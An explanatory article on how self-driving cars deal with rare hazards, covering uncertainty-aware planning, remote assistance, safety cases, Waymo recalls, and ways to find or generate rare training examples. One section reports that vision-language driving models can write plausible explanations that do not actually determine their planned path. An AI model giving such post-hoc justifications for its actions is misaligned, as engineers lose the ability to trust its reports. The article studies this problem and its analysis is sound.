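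The car could also compare the description with its lidar grid. If the VLM reports a fallen tree 20 metres ahead and the laser rays pass through that space, the tree is probably not there. This check works less well for thin or distant objects, which lidar can miss.

### The time it takes to write an explanation

VLMs produce text one piece at a time, and the car keeps moving while they do. Huang and colleagues built a version of nuVLA that writes out its reasoning before it plans. It took 1.71 seconds per sample, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 24 metres. The version that plans without writing took 0.20 seconds, during which the car travels about 3 metres. In Bao and colleagues' tests, the trained models needed between 4.5 and 7 seconds per frame, during which a car at the same speed travels about 62 to 97 metres.

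The best-supported remedy is to train the model with explanations but not have it generate them while driving. Huang and colleagues' model scored 73.1 without writing anything while planning. The planned path still benefits from the training, but the car has no description to show an engineer or pass to another part of the system.

Another option is to run a slow model only when the fast network is uncertain, much as the commonsense system does with its rules. This saves time on ordinary frames, but the trigger can miss many of the frames that need the slow model, as in the animal test.

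### Explanations that don't determine the action

A model can write a sensible explanation and still plan a bad path, because "slow down for the worker" fits many paths, including some that brake too late. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the version that wrote out its reasoning and used it to plan scored 70.2, while the comparable version that wrote nothing scored 70.9. Writing out the reasoning did not improve the score, so an engineer shouldn't assume that the text explains why the car chose its path.

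The way researchers produce the training explanations adds to this doubt. A VLM wrote most of nuReasoning's explanations after being given the path the car later took, and human experts then checked them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these texts explain the observed behaviour and don't recover the driver's intentions. A model trained on them may learn to justify a path, whether or not the justification played any part in choosing it.

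Bao and colleagues address part of the problem by checking their annotations with rules. If the annotated action is "turn left" but the recorded path goes straight, the system flags the frame for a person to correct. This gives the model consistent training examples, but it doesn't ensure that the model's path follows from its explanation. A researcher could test this by changing the explanation, for example from "the worker is holding a stop sign" to "the road is clear", and checking whether the path changes.

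The hand-written rules don't have this problem. When three cars change lane and the commonsense system adds an obstacle, the lane changes are the actual reason for adding it, and an engineer who disagrees can edit the rule. But someone has to write a rule for each kind of situation, and the long tail is difficult because there are so many kinds. A VLM covers far more of them, though its explanations are harder to trust.

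## What the vehicle does when it is unsure

Suppose a car driving at 50 km/h detects an object in the lane ahead that could be a plastic bag or a rock. An occupancy grid can't tell the two apart. The car can continue, slow down, steer around the object, stop, or ask a human in a remote office.

### Comparing the costs

How bad each action is depends on whether the object is a bag or a rock. The numbers below are invented, but their order is plausible.

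| Action | Cost if it is a bag | Cost if it is a rock |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,000 |
| Slow down | 2 | 100 |
| Steer into the next lane | 10 | 10 |
| Stop and ask a remote human | 25 | 45 |
| Stop and wait | 60 | 60 |

Slowing down lowers the penalty if the object is a rock, because the car gets a better look and, at worst, hits it more gently. Steering around the object carries the same penalty whether or not it is a rock, since the car misses it and only takes on the risk of changing lane. Asking the remote human carries a penalty 20 higher if the object is a rock, because the human is assumed to mistake 2% of rocks for harmless objects.

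As in the earlier deer example, each expected cost is the sum of the two costs, each weighted by its probability, where p is the probability that the object is solid.

| p | Continue | Slow down | Steer | Ask | Stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.1 | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| 3% | 30 | 4.9 | 10 | 26 | 60 |
| 20% | 200 | 22 | 10 | 29 | 60 |
| 60% | 600 | 61 | 10 | 37 | 60 |

The car should continue if p is below about 0.2%, slow down if p is between 0.2% and 8%, and steer around the object if p is above 8%. If another vehicle occupies the next lane, the car should slow down if p is between 0.2% and 29% and ask for help if p is above 29%. If it also cannot connect to the remote office, it should stop only if p is above 59%.

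A classifier's 99% probability that the object is a bag is therefore not enough to justify keeping speed. But an OOD alarm alone may also be too weak a reason to slow down. In the earlier false-alarm example, only one alarm in about 5,300 was real, so p is about 0.02% and continuing has the lowest expected loss. The planner needs a probability that is accurate even when it is very small, and checking a probability of 0.2% takes thousands of similar sightings.

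The costs also change with the traffic. If a lorry is following closely, slowing down for a bag might cost 30 instead of 2. The car should then keep its speed if p is below 1% and steer around the object if p is higher, even though the object looks the same.

Sometimes the car has to slow down before there is anything to detect. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica hit a child who had got out of a queuing car and run into the road between two vehicles. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) reports that the NTSB's preliminary findings put the robotaxi's speed at 17 mph (27 km/h) and that the child reported minor injuries. At a braking rate of 7 m/s², a car needs about 4 metres to stop from 17 mph and 1.4 metres from 10 mph, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. The NTSB had not finished its investigation, so it is unclear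 whether a lower speed would have been reasonable there. An OOD score could not have triggered a lower speed in advance, because the car could see only ordinary traffic until the child appeared.

### Choosing the plan with the best worst case

A cost table requires engineers to list the possible outcomes in advance. Filos, Tigas and colleagues avoid this in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) by having the planner imitate an expert driver. They train an ensemble of networks on recorded drives. Each network takes the scene x and a candidate plan y, and outputs log q(y | x), the log-likelihood that the expert would follow that plan.

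Robust imitative planning (RIP) picks the plan whose worst score is best:

y* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y | x),

where k runs over the networks. A further term favours plans that end near the destination.

Suppose a car that has never seen a roundabout reaches one. The scores below are invented.

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 |
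| Sharp left into oncoming traffic | −8 | −2 | −6 | −5.3 | −8 |
| Slow down and follow the curve | −4 | −4 | −5 | −4.3 | −5 |

Two networks give the straight path a high score, perhaps because most roads in their training data were straight. The third rates it about 3,000 times less likely than they do. A planner that averages the scores would drive over the island, while RIP follows the curve because no network gives it a very low score.

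RIP decides whether to ask for help by measuring the networks' disagreement, which is the variance of their scores for the chosen plan. The variance is 0.2 for the curve and 14.2 for the straight path. If the threshold is 5, the car follows the curve without asking, whereas the planner that chose the straight path would have asked first. Filos and colleagues set the threshold on separate validation data to keep the share of missed problems at a chosen level.

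RIP was tested on CARNOVEL, a set of tasks in the CARLA simulator. The networks learned from the simulator's autopilot in one town, then had to drive on hills, unusual turns and roundabouts that were missing from the training data. The table shows how often the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
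| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The last three planners differ only in how they combine the scores, so the change from 6% to 42% on roundabouts is good evidence that the choice of rule matters. Averaging did nearly as well as the worst-case rule, and better on hills, so most of the benefit came from using every network's score rather than from assuming the worst. The evidence on safety is weaker than the success rates suggest. On roundabouts the worst-case planner had 4.3 infractions per kilometre (in the benchmark's units) against 4.6 for an older imitation method, a difference well within the margin of error.

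For each method, Filos and colleagues also took 50 scenes that ended in a crash and looked at the uncertainty four seconds earlier. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the single network's likelihood was not. When the car could ask for demonstrations and learn from them while driving, its success rate rose with the number it received. The simulator's autopilot provided these demonstrations instantly, which no human could do. The researchers warn that a network updated this way may forget what it learned before.

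RIP has two weaknesses that matter for rare events. Like any ensemble, it can't detect a mistake that all its networks share, so the car would neither avoid the dangerous plan nor ask for help. RIP also always returns a plan, even when every plan scores badly, so the car still needs a separate rule for when to give up.

### Keeping away from uncertain ground

A newer planner, described by Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, uses a single network and puts the uncertainty into a map. From camera images the network predicts an overhead map and, for each pixel, how uncertain its class scores are. It adds random noise of that size to the scores several times and averages the results to get p, the probability that the pixel is drivable. The safety score is

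S = p (1 − H) + 0.5 H,

where H is the entropy of the choice between drivable and not drivable, in bits. A pixel with p = 0.95 gets 0.82, one with p = 0.60 gets 0.50, and one with p = 0.05 gets 0.18. Each candidate path gets the lowest score along its length. A path that is 95% safe except for one patch at 60% therefore gets 0.50, and the planner would prefer one that is 90% safe throughout, which gets 0.71.

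The entropy term makes the scores of doubtful pixels nearly equal (p = 0.60 and p = 0.70 give S = 0.50 and 0.52), so the choice between them depends on the path's other merits. It never changes which of two pixels ranks higher, because S always rises with p.

Ryu and colleagues tested SUPER-AD on recordings of difficult and safety-critical scenes. The human drivers scored 89.7 on a scale from 0 to 100.

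| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Camera network without the overhead map | 59.7 |
| With the map but no uncertainty | 66.6 |
| With the map and uncertainty | 69.2 |
| With a lane-following rule as well | 69.7 |

The best rival, which also used lidar, scored 67.3. Most of SUPER-AD's improvement came from the map, which added 6.9 points, while the uncertainty added 2.6. When the lane-following rule was already in place, adding uncertainty lowered the route-progress measure from 84.8 to 83.3, so the extra caution made the car slightly slower.

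SUPER-AD estimates only aleatoric uncertainty. It would keep the car away from a dark patch behind a lorry, much as UnsDrive keeps it away from unseen space, but its map might show no uncertainty around a mattress in bright daylight. Ryu and colleagues suggest that future work also estimate the model's own uncertainty.

### Stopping can also cause harm

When no plan is good enough, the car has to abandon the trip and reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering society that defines the levels of driving automation, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Some systems can hand control to a human driver first, but a driverless car has to reach this state by itself.

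When its perception is uncertain, the vehicle can stop in its lane or pull over. Stopping in the lane is simple but dangerous on a motorway, where a car approaching from behind at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second. Pulling over gets the vehicle out of the way, but it must find free space using the same uncertain perception.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). In its recall filing that November, Cruise said the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision.

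Pulling over may well be right after a minor side collision, because it clears the lane, but it is far more harmful if someone is under the car. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 60 to staying still, 5 to moving, and 100,000 to moving with a person trapped underneath. Moving is then worthwhile only if the chance of a trapped person is below about 1 in 1,800. The chance is far higher than that after an impact with a pedestrian, so a planner making this comparison would have stayed where it was unless it assigned a very high probability to the pedestrian being clear of the car.

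Staying still isn't always safe either. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026 that some of these cars had blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. A penalty of 60 for stopping and waiting is much too low when a fire engine is behind the car. The planner therefore has to work out what the car would block before stopping when it is uncertain.

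### Asking a human

Remote assistance lets a car send a request for help, usually with camera images, to a human operator outside the vehicle. Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated these services, told NHTSA that companies' policies, standards and qualifications for these operators vary widely.

A remote operator is too slow to help with most sudden hazards. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres before receiving it, so the car normally has to be stopped or almost stopped already. Requests can also arrive together. Suppose 300 cars send requests about the same blocked district within a minute, each request takes 30 seconds to handle, and 50 operators are available. The last car waits about three minutes for its answer and may add to the blockage in the meantime.

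A remote operator's answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported by Land Line, the car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An operator in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody crashed. Five weeks earlier, Waymo had filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with NHTSA because its cars sometimes stopped for school buses but moved off too early.

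The robotaxi did what a cautious design should do: it stopped and asked. What it lacked was a way to question the answer. Suppose the car had been 90% sure that the signals were active, and that operators answer correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155,

or about 16%. That is far too high for driving past a bus full of children, and asking a second operator would cost little while the car is already stopped. These figures are invented, and the preliminary findings don't show how sure the robotaxi was. But the calculation applies to any design in which the car has evidence of its own, because a human's answer should change the car's estimate without replacing it.

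### Making the case that the system is safe

Before a driverless car goes into service, its developers have to argue that all these parts are safe together. They usually do this with a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments. Engineers start with the hazards of the whole vehicle and use them to derive requirements for each learned component, such as the pedestrian detector. They then collect evidence that each component meets its requirements within the ODD.

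OOD detection supports the part of the argument about the vehicle after release. The tests and training data cover only the conditions the engineers assumed, so a monitor in the car checks whether those assumptions still hold. The developers also have to specify how the car responds when the monitor raises an alarm, and how engineers then find and correct the cause. An FPR95 from a benchmark supports only a small part of this argument.

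A rough calculation shows what else it needs. Suppose the car meets an unfamiliar hazard 10 times per million miles, the monitor catches 95% of them, and the fallback handles 98% of those it catches. If every other hazard causes a crash, the rate is

10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.69 crashes per million miles.

Without the monitor, hazards would cause 10 crashes per million miles. But if false alarms make the car stop needlessly every 10 miles, and one such stop in 100,000 causes a crash, the false alarms add one crash per million miles. That would be more than the hazards cause with the monitor running. Reducing needless stops to one every 1,000 miles would lower the added crashes to 0.01 per million miles. A safety case that counts only the hazards caught would leave out the crashes caused by false alarms.

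The international standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the specification is incomplete or the system doesn't perform well enough. The standard's term for these causes is "functional insufficiencies". It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios individually, then improve the system or restrict where it drives. They can't test unknown hazardous scenarios individually, so the standard calls for them to search for such scenarios, show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and keep monitoring after release.

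An OOD monitor can help engineers find unknown scenarios, because each alarm they examine may reveal one. It can't show how many remain, because some may raise no alarm.

Driving without harm gives more direct evidence, but it takes a long time. If harmful events occur at a rate λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−λN). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 100 million miles, a developer needs about 300 million miles without such an event. A fleet of 4,488 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would take 11 months to drive that far. The software would have to stay the same throughout, or the developer would have to argue that no update had made it worse. In Koopman's long-tail calculation, a fleet can drive a billion miles and still meet only about 1% of the kinds of surprise.

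US regulators are still working on rules for such evidence. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* announced that the agency had begun developing performance standards for automated vehicles and drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

### Objects missed and situations misjudged

Waymo's recalls suggest that obstacle detection is one part of the system that fails in practice. Between 2022 and 2024, its cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* attributes these to software that sometimes failed to detect thin or semi-stationary objects. Better obstacle detection should prevent this kind of failure.

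In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers the flood recall of May 2026, Waymo stated that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane it possibly couldn't cross. The recall followed a flood in San Antonio that swept away an empty robotaxi, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. A better flood detector would not have been enough to fix the defect Waymo described, because the car had already detected the flood. In terms of the cost table, it chose "slow down" when the probability of deep water made "stop" the right choice.

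The next recall was for motorway construction zones and involved both kinds of failure. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in April 2026 six cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone.

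The two possible causes need different fixes. A car that fails to recognise a row of cones as a closed lane needs better recognition, while one that recognises the closure but enters it to avoid another hazard needs to weigh the two risks better. Waymo's update addressed both, and also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. This is a sensible use of uncertainty, since slowing down does little harm and the car doesn't have to be sure.

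All of Waymo's driverless cars that could use motorways had the update by 29 June, but the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. One robotaxi tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder. California banned Waymo from its motorways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended motorway trips nationwide and, on 19 November, filed a recall that apparently covers its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

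The overtaking doesn't prove that the car's perception failed. The car may have missed the police cars' lights, or it may have seen every vehicle correctly and treated them as slow traffic, which drivers normally overtake. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo refers only to "unusual circumstances" and says it is still working on a remedy.

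The other recall filed that day, also for 4,488 vehicles, concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less established source, gives the fuller account of the 8 May crash that led to it. A robotaxi stopped at an officer's signal. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before something blocked its view.

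The car probably recognised the signal, since it stopped when told to. But when the officer disappeared from view, it wrongly behaved as if the instruction no longer applied. The tracking software in the Tempe crash made a similar error when it dropped the pedestrian's earlier positions. An OOD detector might well have given no warning, because an officer, crossing traffic and a junction are all familiar. The car needed a rule to keep obeying an instruction to stop until someone cancels it, and to call remote assistance if nobody does. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

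NHTSA's letter of July 2026 covers a wider set of failures near police, firefighters and paramedics. The agency had recorded incidents in which driverless cars drove into active emergency scenes or failed to "recognize and respond to" flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency", a term also used in ISO 21448, and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) links it to several incidents with Waymo cars.

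NHTSA's argument about rarity holds better for emergency scenes in general than for any particular arrangement of vehicles and people. Suppose each car passes an emergency scene once every 500 hours and drives 12 hours a day. One car would then pass a scene about every six weeks, but a fleet of 4,488 would pass about 108 a day. At that rate, developers can't reasonably claim they had no chance to collect examples. Each scene still combines hoses, flares, parked engines and people in its own way, so a particular arrangement may be new. The regulator's argument is strongest against a car that fails to react to flashing lights at all, since these appear at most emergency scenes.

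NHTSA's wording also does not identify the cause. A car that drives into a fire scene may not have detected the flares, may have detected them without classifying the road as closed, or may have classified it as closed but found no better path. To determine which happened, an investigator would need the car's internal records from the seconds before it entered the scene.

### What the crash statistics count

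Waymo's own figures suggest that its cars are much safer than human drivers on average, if the comparisons are fair. Engadget reported in June 2026 that, according to Waymo's safety page, the cars had 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. By November, the company's figure for serious crashes was 95% fewer, according to Rivers.

Waymo chose the comparison and published the result, so independent checks matter. The choice of human benchmark also matters because crash rates vary by city, road type and time of day.

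Even a fair comparison would leave out much of the behaviour in the recalls. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision, so none counts as a crash, nor does blocking an ambulance. A car can have an excellent crash record and still handle roadworks badly, because it drives most of its miles on ordinary roads. To judge how it handles rare events, a regulator would need a figure such as the share of closed lanes and emergency scenes that the fleet passed correctly, which requires counting successes as well as failures.

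## Finding and generating more examples of rare events

A large fleet records plenty of rare events, but the recordings don't improve the software until someone finds them and trains the system on them. Developers do this in a loop. For a donkey on the road, it would run as follows:

1. A car saves a short clip because its OOD score was high, it braked hard, or it asked a remote operator for help.
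2. Engineers see the donkey in the clip and search their archive for more donkeys.
3. Annotators draw boxes around the donkeys and label them.
4. Engineers retrain the network with the new examples.
5. They test it on donkeys they kept out of the training data, and on ordinary traffic to make sure nothing got worse.
6. They install the new software in the cars, which go on saving clips.

### Choosing what to label

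Labelling is slow, so developers want to label the frames that will improve the network most. In active learning, they use the current network to help choose them. The simplest version, uncertainty sampling, picks the frames with the most uncertain predictions.

Many of those frames are of little use. The network is very uncertain about a pedestrian blurred by raindrops, but a label can't restore the missing detail. Annotators may also disagree about such a frame, which adds wrong labels to the training data. Other frames are merely hard, such as one showing a cyclist eight pixels tall whom the network would recognise a second later anyway.

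If 99 of every 100 uncertain frames are blurred or hard to interpret, and one shows something unfamiliar, then labeling 1,000 uncertain frames yields ten useful ones. At ten frames per second, all ten could come from one second of video of the same donkey.

Choosing frames on which an ensemble disagrees filters out many of the blurry ones, and grouping similar frames and labelling only one from each group removes repeats. Neither method helps find a bear that every network in the ensemble confidently labels "pedestrian", so the first step of the loop also needs triggers that don't depend on the networks' confidence, such as hard braking.

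### Searching for a donkey

The second step is a search problem, and *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) measures how well current models solve it. The dataset combines 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets, and annotators checked every image for 90 rare kinds of object and scene, including deer, people on crutches, open car boots and fog. This took eight months and averaged more than a minute per image, or over 7,000 hours in total. Few developers could repeat that for each new batch of recordings.

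The 30 rarest of the 90 categories each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images with public annotations. In *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, Mostipak counts about 125,000 traffic cones but only 32 firefighters, 14 donkeys (in nine images) and 6 medical personnel. Mostipak works for Voxel51, which sells software for searching such data.

In the benchmark, a model receives a query and ranks the test images by how well they match it. The query is either text, such as "rollator" with a few longer descriptions, or five example pictures. Most of the models turn the query and the images into feature vectors, as CLIP does, and compare their directions. The score is the average precision (AP) of this ranking.

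The best model, NARADIO, averaged 14.3% over the 90 categories with text queries and 8.3% with example pictures. The table shows its AP for some text queries beside the best result from any of the eight models.

| Query | NARADIO | Best of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| Person with sticks or crutches | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Firefighter | 7.3% | 41.5% |
| Medical personnel | 7.2% | 7.2% |
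| Wheelchair | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Fog | 1.6% | 87.3% |
| Donkey | 0.1% | 0.2% |

NARADIO compares the query with thousands of patches of each image, which helps it find small objects but apparently not fog, where the whole image matters. Another model, BLIP2, scored 13.5% on the largest third of objects and 1.5% on the smallest third. Fine-tuning BLIP2 on SearchAD's training images raised its average score for text queries from 9.1% to 12.1%.

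Embacher and colleagues call these results unsatisfactory, but a ranking with a low AP can still save a lot of work. If only one test image showed a donkey, an AP of 0.22% would mean it ranked about 450th. At five seconds per image, a person would reach it in about 38 minutes, whereas looking through all 78,832 test images would take about 110 hours.

Similarly, 88% of NARADIO's top 50 results for "open trunk" were correct, although its test AP for that category was only 7.6%. AP also counts the relevant images that rank far down the list. A developer can ignore those when collecting 50 training examples, but not when estimating how often the fleet has encountered an open trunk.

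The models also confuse an object with pictures of it. A NARADIO search for cows returned more animal warning signs than a search for the signs themselves. A person therefore has to check the results before they become training labels.

Search time matters too, since engineers rarely get a query right the first time. With an index that groups similar images in advance, BLIP2 searched the test set in 0.28 seconds. GroundingDINO, a detector that reprocesses every image for each new query, took 21 to 23 hours.

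### Finding rare events without labels

Developers can search for a specific rare object, such as a donkey, only if they have already thought of it or come across one. In *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) looked for unusual moments without specifying what they should contain. They cut 100 hours of test drives in Europe into six-second windows and described each window with a few features, such as rain, glare, road surface, lane keeping, collision risk and relative change in speed. Slowing by 20 km/h is a relative change of 0.1 from 200 km/h, but 0.67 from 30 km/h.

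Their method builds on the isolation forest, which repeatedly divides the windows by choosing a feature and a cut-off at random. An unusual window tends to end up alone after only a few cuts. Its anomaly score is

s = 2^(−h/c),

where h is the average number of cuts needed and c is a constant, about 10.2 when each tree uses 256 windows. A window isolated after 5 cuts scores 0.71, and one that needs 12 cuts scores 0.44. In the version that worked best, the features first pass through 50 neural networks with random, untrained weights. This mixes the features, so a window can stand out because of an odd combination even if each value is ordinary.

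Nobody had labelled the recordings, so the researchers wrote rules to produce stand-in labels, such as "severe rain on a dry road" and "bad lane keeping in severe rain". Of the 100 windows with the highest scores, 84 matched the rules, compared with 65 for a plain isolation forest and 12 for a random selection. (The 12 is surprisingly high, because the rules labelled only about 2% of the data.)

The rules use the same features as the method, so this mostly shows that the method finds extreme values and odd combinations of those features. One such combination, severe rain on a dry road, is probably a sensor fault. The features don't reveal a donkey if the car passes it at a steady speed on a dry day. The method suits events that change how the car drives. Le and colleagues found some of these when they watched the clips, including a car ahead that changed lane without signalling and forced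 sudden braking.

### Making rare examples count for more

Fourteen labelled examples of donkeys would have little effect on a network that also trains on hundreds of thousands of cars. Developers can show the network the rare images more often (oversampling) or multiply the training loss on rare objects (reweighting). In nuScenes, weighting each wheelchair 980 times as heavily as each car would give the two classes the same total influence.

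Reweighting and oversampling have the same effect on average, but oversampling is less noisy. Most training batches contain no example of a very rare event. Reweighting doesn't change this, so the few batches that do contain a rare frame have a very large effect on training. Oversampling rare frames to 1% of the data puts about ten in each batch of 1,000.

Neither method adds any information. A network trained 980 times as often on the few wheelchairs in nuScenes may memorise them, and any mistake in their labels also counts 980 times. Developers can use a smaller weight, such as the square root of the ratio, about 31.

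The cost falls on the common classes, and it can look deceptively small. In this invented example, the vehicle meets 98,000 cars and 100 wheelchairs:

| Training | Wheelchairs found | Cars labelled "wheelchair" | "Wheelchair" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 40 | 98 (0.1%) | 29% |
| Reweighted | 80 | 980 (1%) | 7.5% |

Reweighting doubles the number of wheelchairs found and lowers accuracy on cars by less than one percentage point. But there are so many cars that false wheelchair detections outnumber real ones by 12 to 1. Developers can correct for this by multiplying the network's odds by the true ratio of the classes. The odds for an ambiguous patch then return from even to 980 to 1 in favor of "car", and the planner can adjust its caution to those odds. The correction preserves whatever the network learned about the appearance of wheelchairs.

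In the experiments described earlier, adding an estimate of unfamiliarity to training on laser scans helped mainly the minority classes, but limiting the common roadworks clips in nuReasoning lowered the planning score.

### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

If the archive holds too few examples, developers can generate more. Adding artificial objects to street photographs has helped detectors find real obstacles, as described earlier. A world model generates video of how a scene develops in response to what the car does.

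Waymo announced such a model on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in text, choose the car's actions, or rearrange the road and the other traffic. They can also supply an ordinary dashcam video, which the model converts into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The output includes camera images and lidar data.

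The examples from Waymo (2026) include an elephant, a tornado and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Engineers can also replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different route, to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Waymo says that methods which only reconstruct the recording break down when the new route differs too much from the original.

The announcement contains no measurements of whether any of this improves driving on real roads. One published scene shows a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and three months later Waymo recalled its cars because they might not stop at flooded lanes. Waymo may never have used that scene for training, but the recall shows that a company can simulate a hazard that its cars still handle badly.

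To measure the benefit, developers could train one detector with synthetic elephants and another without, then test both on real recordings of elephants. They would need to check the synthetic lidar separately, because the underlying model learned from ordinary video and Waymo trained it to produce lidar afterwards. A detector could learn some quirk of the synthetic laser points that doesn't appear in real lidar recordings of elephants.

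*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. World models usually generate the most ordinary outcomes. If a planned manoeuvre ends in a collision in 1% of the model's possible futures, ten random videos have only about a 10% chance of showing a collision.

Their world model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into video. With the same camera frames and planned path, the same noise always gives the same video, so choosing the noise chooses the future. STRESSDREAM searches for suitable noise in repeated steps:

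1. The model generates a video from the current noise.
2. A VLM answers whether the video matches a description such as "a collision occurs". The score is log p(yes) − log p(no), which is −1.39 if the probability of "yes" is 20% and 2.20 if it is 90%.
3. The method changes the noise slightly in the direction that raises the score.

The search could raise the score by producing noise unlike the noise used to train the model, which gives implausible videos. A second term therefore keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. In the driving tests the noise has 921,600 values, so its length as a vector should stay close to 960, the square root of that number. The term also penalises patterns that random noise would not contain.

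The researchers first checked this on a simple simulated car whose possible failures they could calculate exactly. The full method found most of the possible failures. It rarely generated impossible ones, but generated many without the second term.

In the driving tests, the model predicted 25 frames from a front camera. On 300 recorded examples, STRESSDREAM produced the requested event more reliably than random sampling with the same amount of computation. The largest measured benefits were in tests with robot arms, where the share of failures it detected rose from 54% to 94%. When the researchers then retrained a robot's control policy, giving a tenth of the usual weight to demonstrations that failed in the steered videos, task success rose from 39% to 71%. This is a strong result for reweighting by risk, but they did not repeat the experiment with a driving policy.

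| | Waymo World Model | STRESSDREAM, driving tests |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, driving actions, scene layout or ordinary video | Camera frames, planned path, text describing an outcome |
| Output | Camera images and lidar | Front-camera video |
| Evidence presented | Example scenes | Comparison with random sampling on 300 recorded examples |
| Measured effect on real driving | None reported | None reported |

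### Whether a generator can produce the unexpected

A generator may only be able to produce rare events that resemble its training data. Seo and colleagues tested a version of this by trying to generate collisions with a world model that had never trained on any. Even with steering, its videos matched the description of a collision less well than random videos from a model that had trained on collisions. They warn that "plausible" here means plausible according to the model, which may differ from what is physically possible.

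Waymo addresses this by starting from Genie 3, a model trained on far more than driving data. Waymo's cars may never have encountered an elephant, but Genie 3's training videos probably include many. The model can therefore generate a much wider range of scenes, though an engineer still has to think of asking for an elephant.

STRESSDREAM partly avoids that second limit because its prompt can specify an outcome, such as a collision, without specifying the cause. The model might then generate a cause that no engineer had thought of, such as a van reversing out of a driveway, though it would still have to be a kind of cause the model had learned.

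A generator is therefore most useful after the fleet has found the first example. Engineers could use one clip of a donkey to generate scenes with donkeys at night, in rain and behind parked cars. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, this would help with the 1% that testing had already found, but much less with the other 99%.

### Whether a known failure stays fixed

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that finding a failure doesn't guarantee a lasting fix. All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Atlanta's school district reported six cases between May and 11 November 2025 in which Waymo robotaxis drove past such buses (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). Austin's district documented 19 more, including one in which a student was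 still in the road (*Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, NPR, 2025).

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November. Waymo's chief safety officer said the update made the cars better than human drivers in this area, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's count had risen to 20 by 1 December.

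BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* adds that Austin's district listed at least five violations after Waymo had told it the problem was fixed. Those five seem to come from the district's letter of 20 November, so some may have happened while Waymo was still installing the update.

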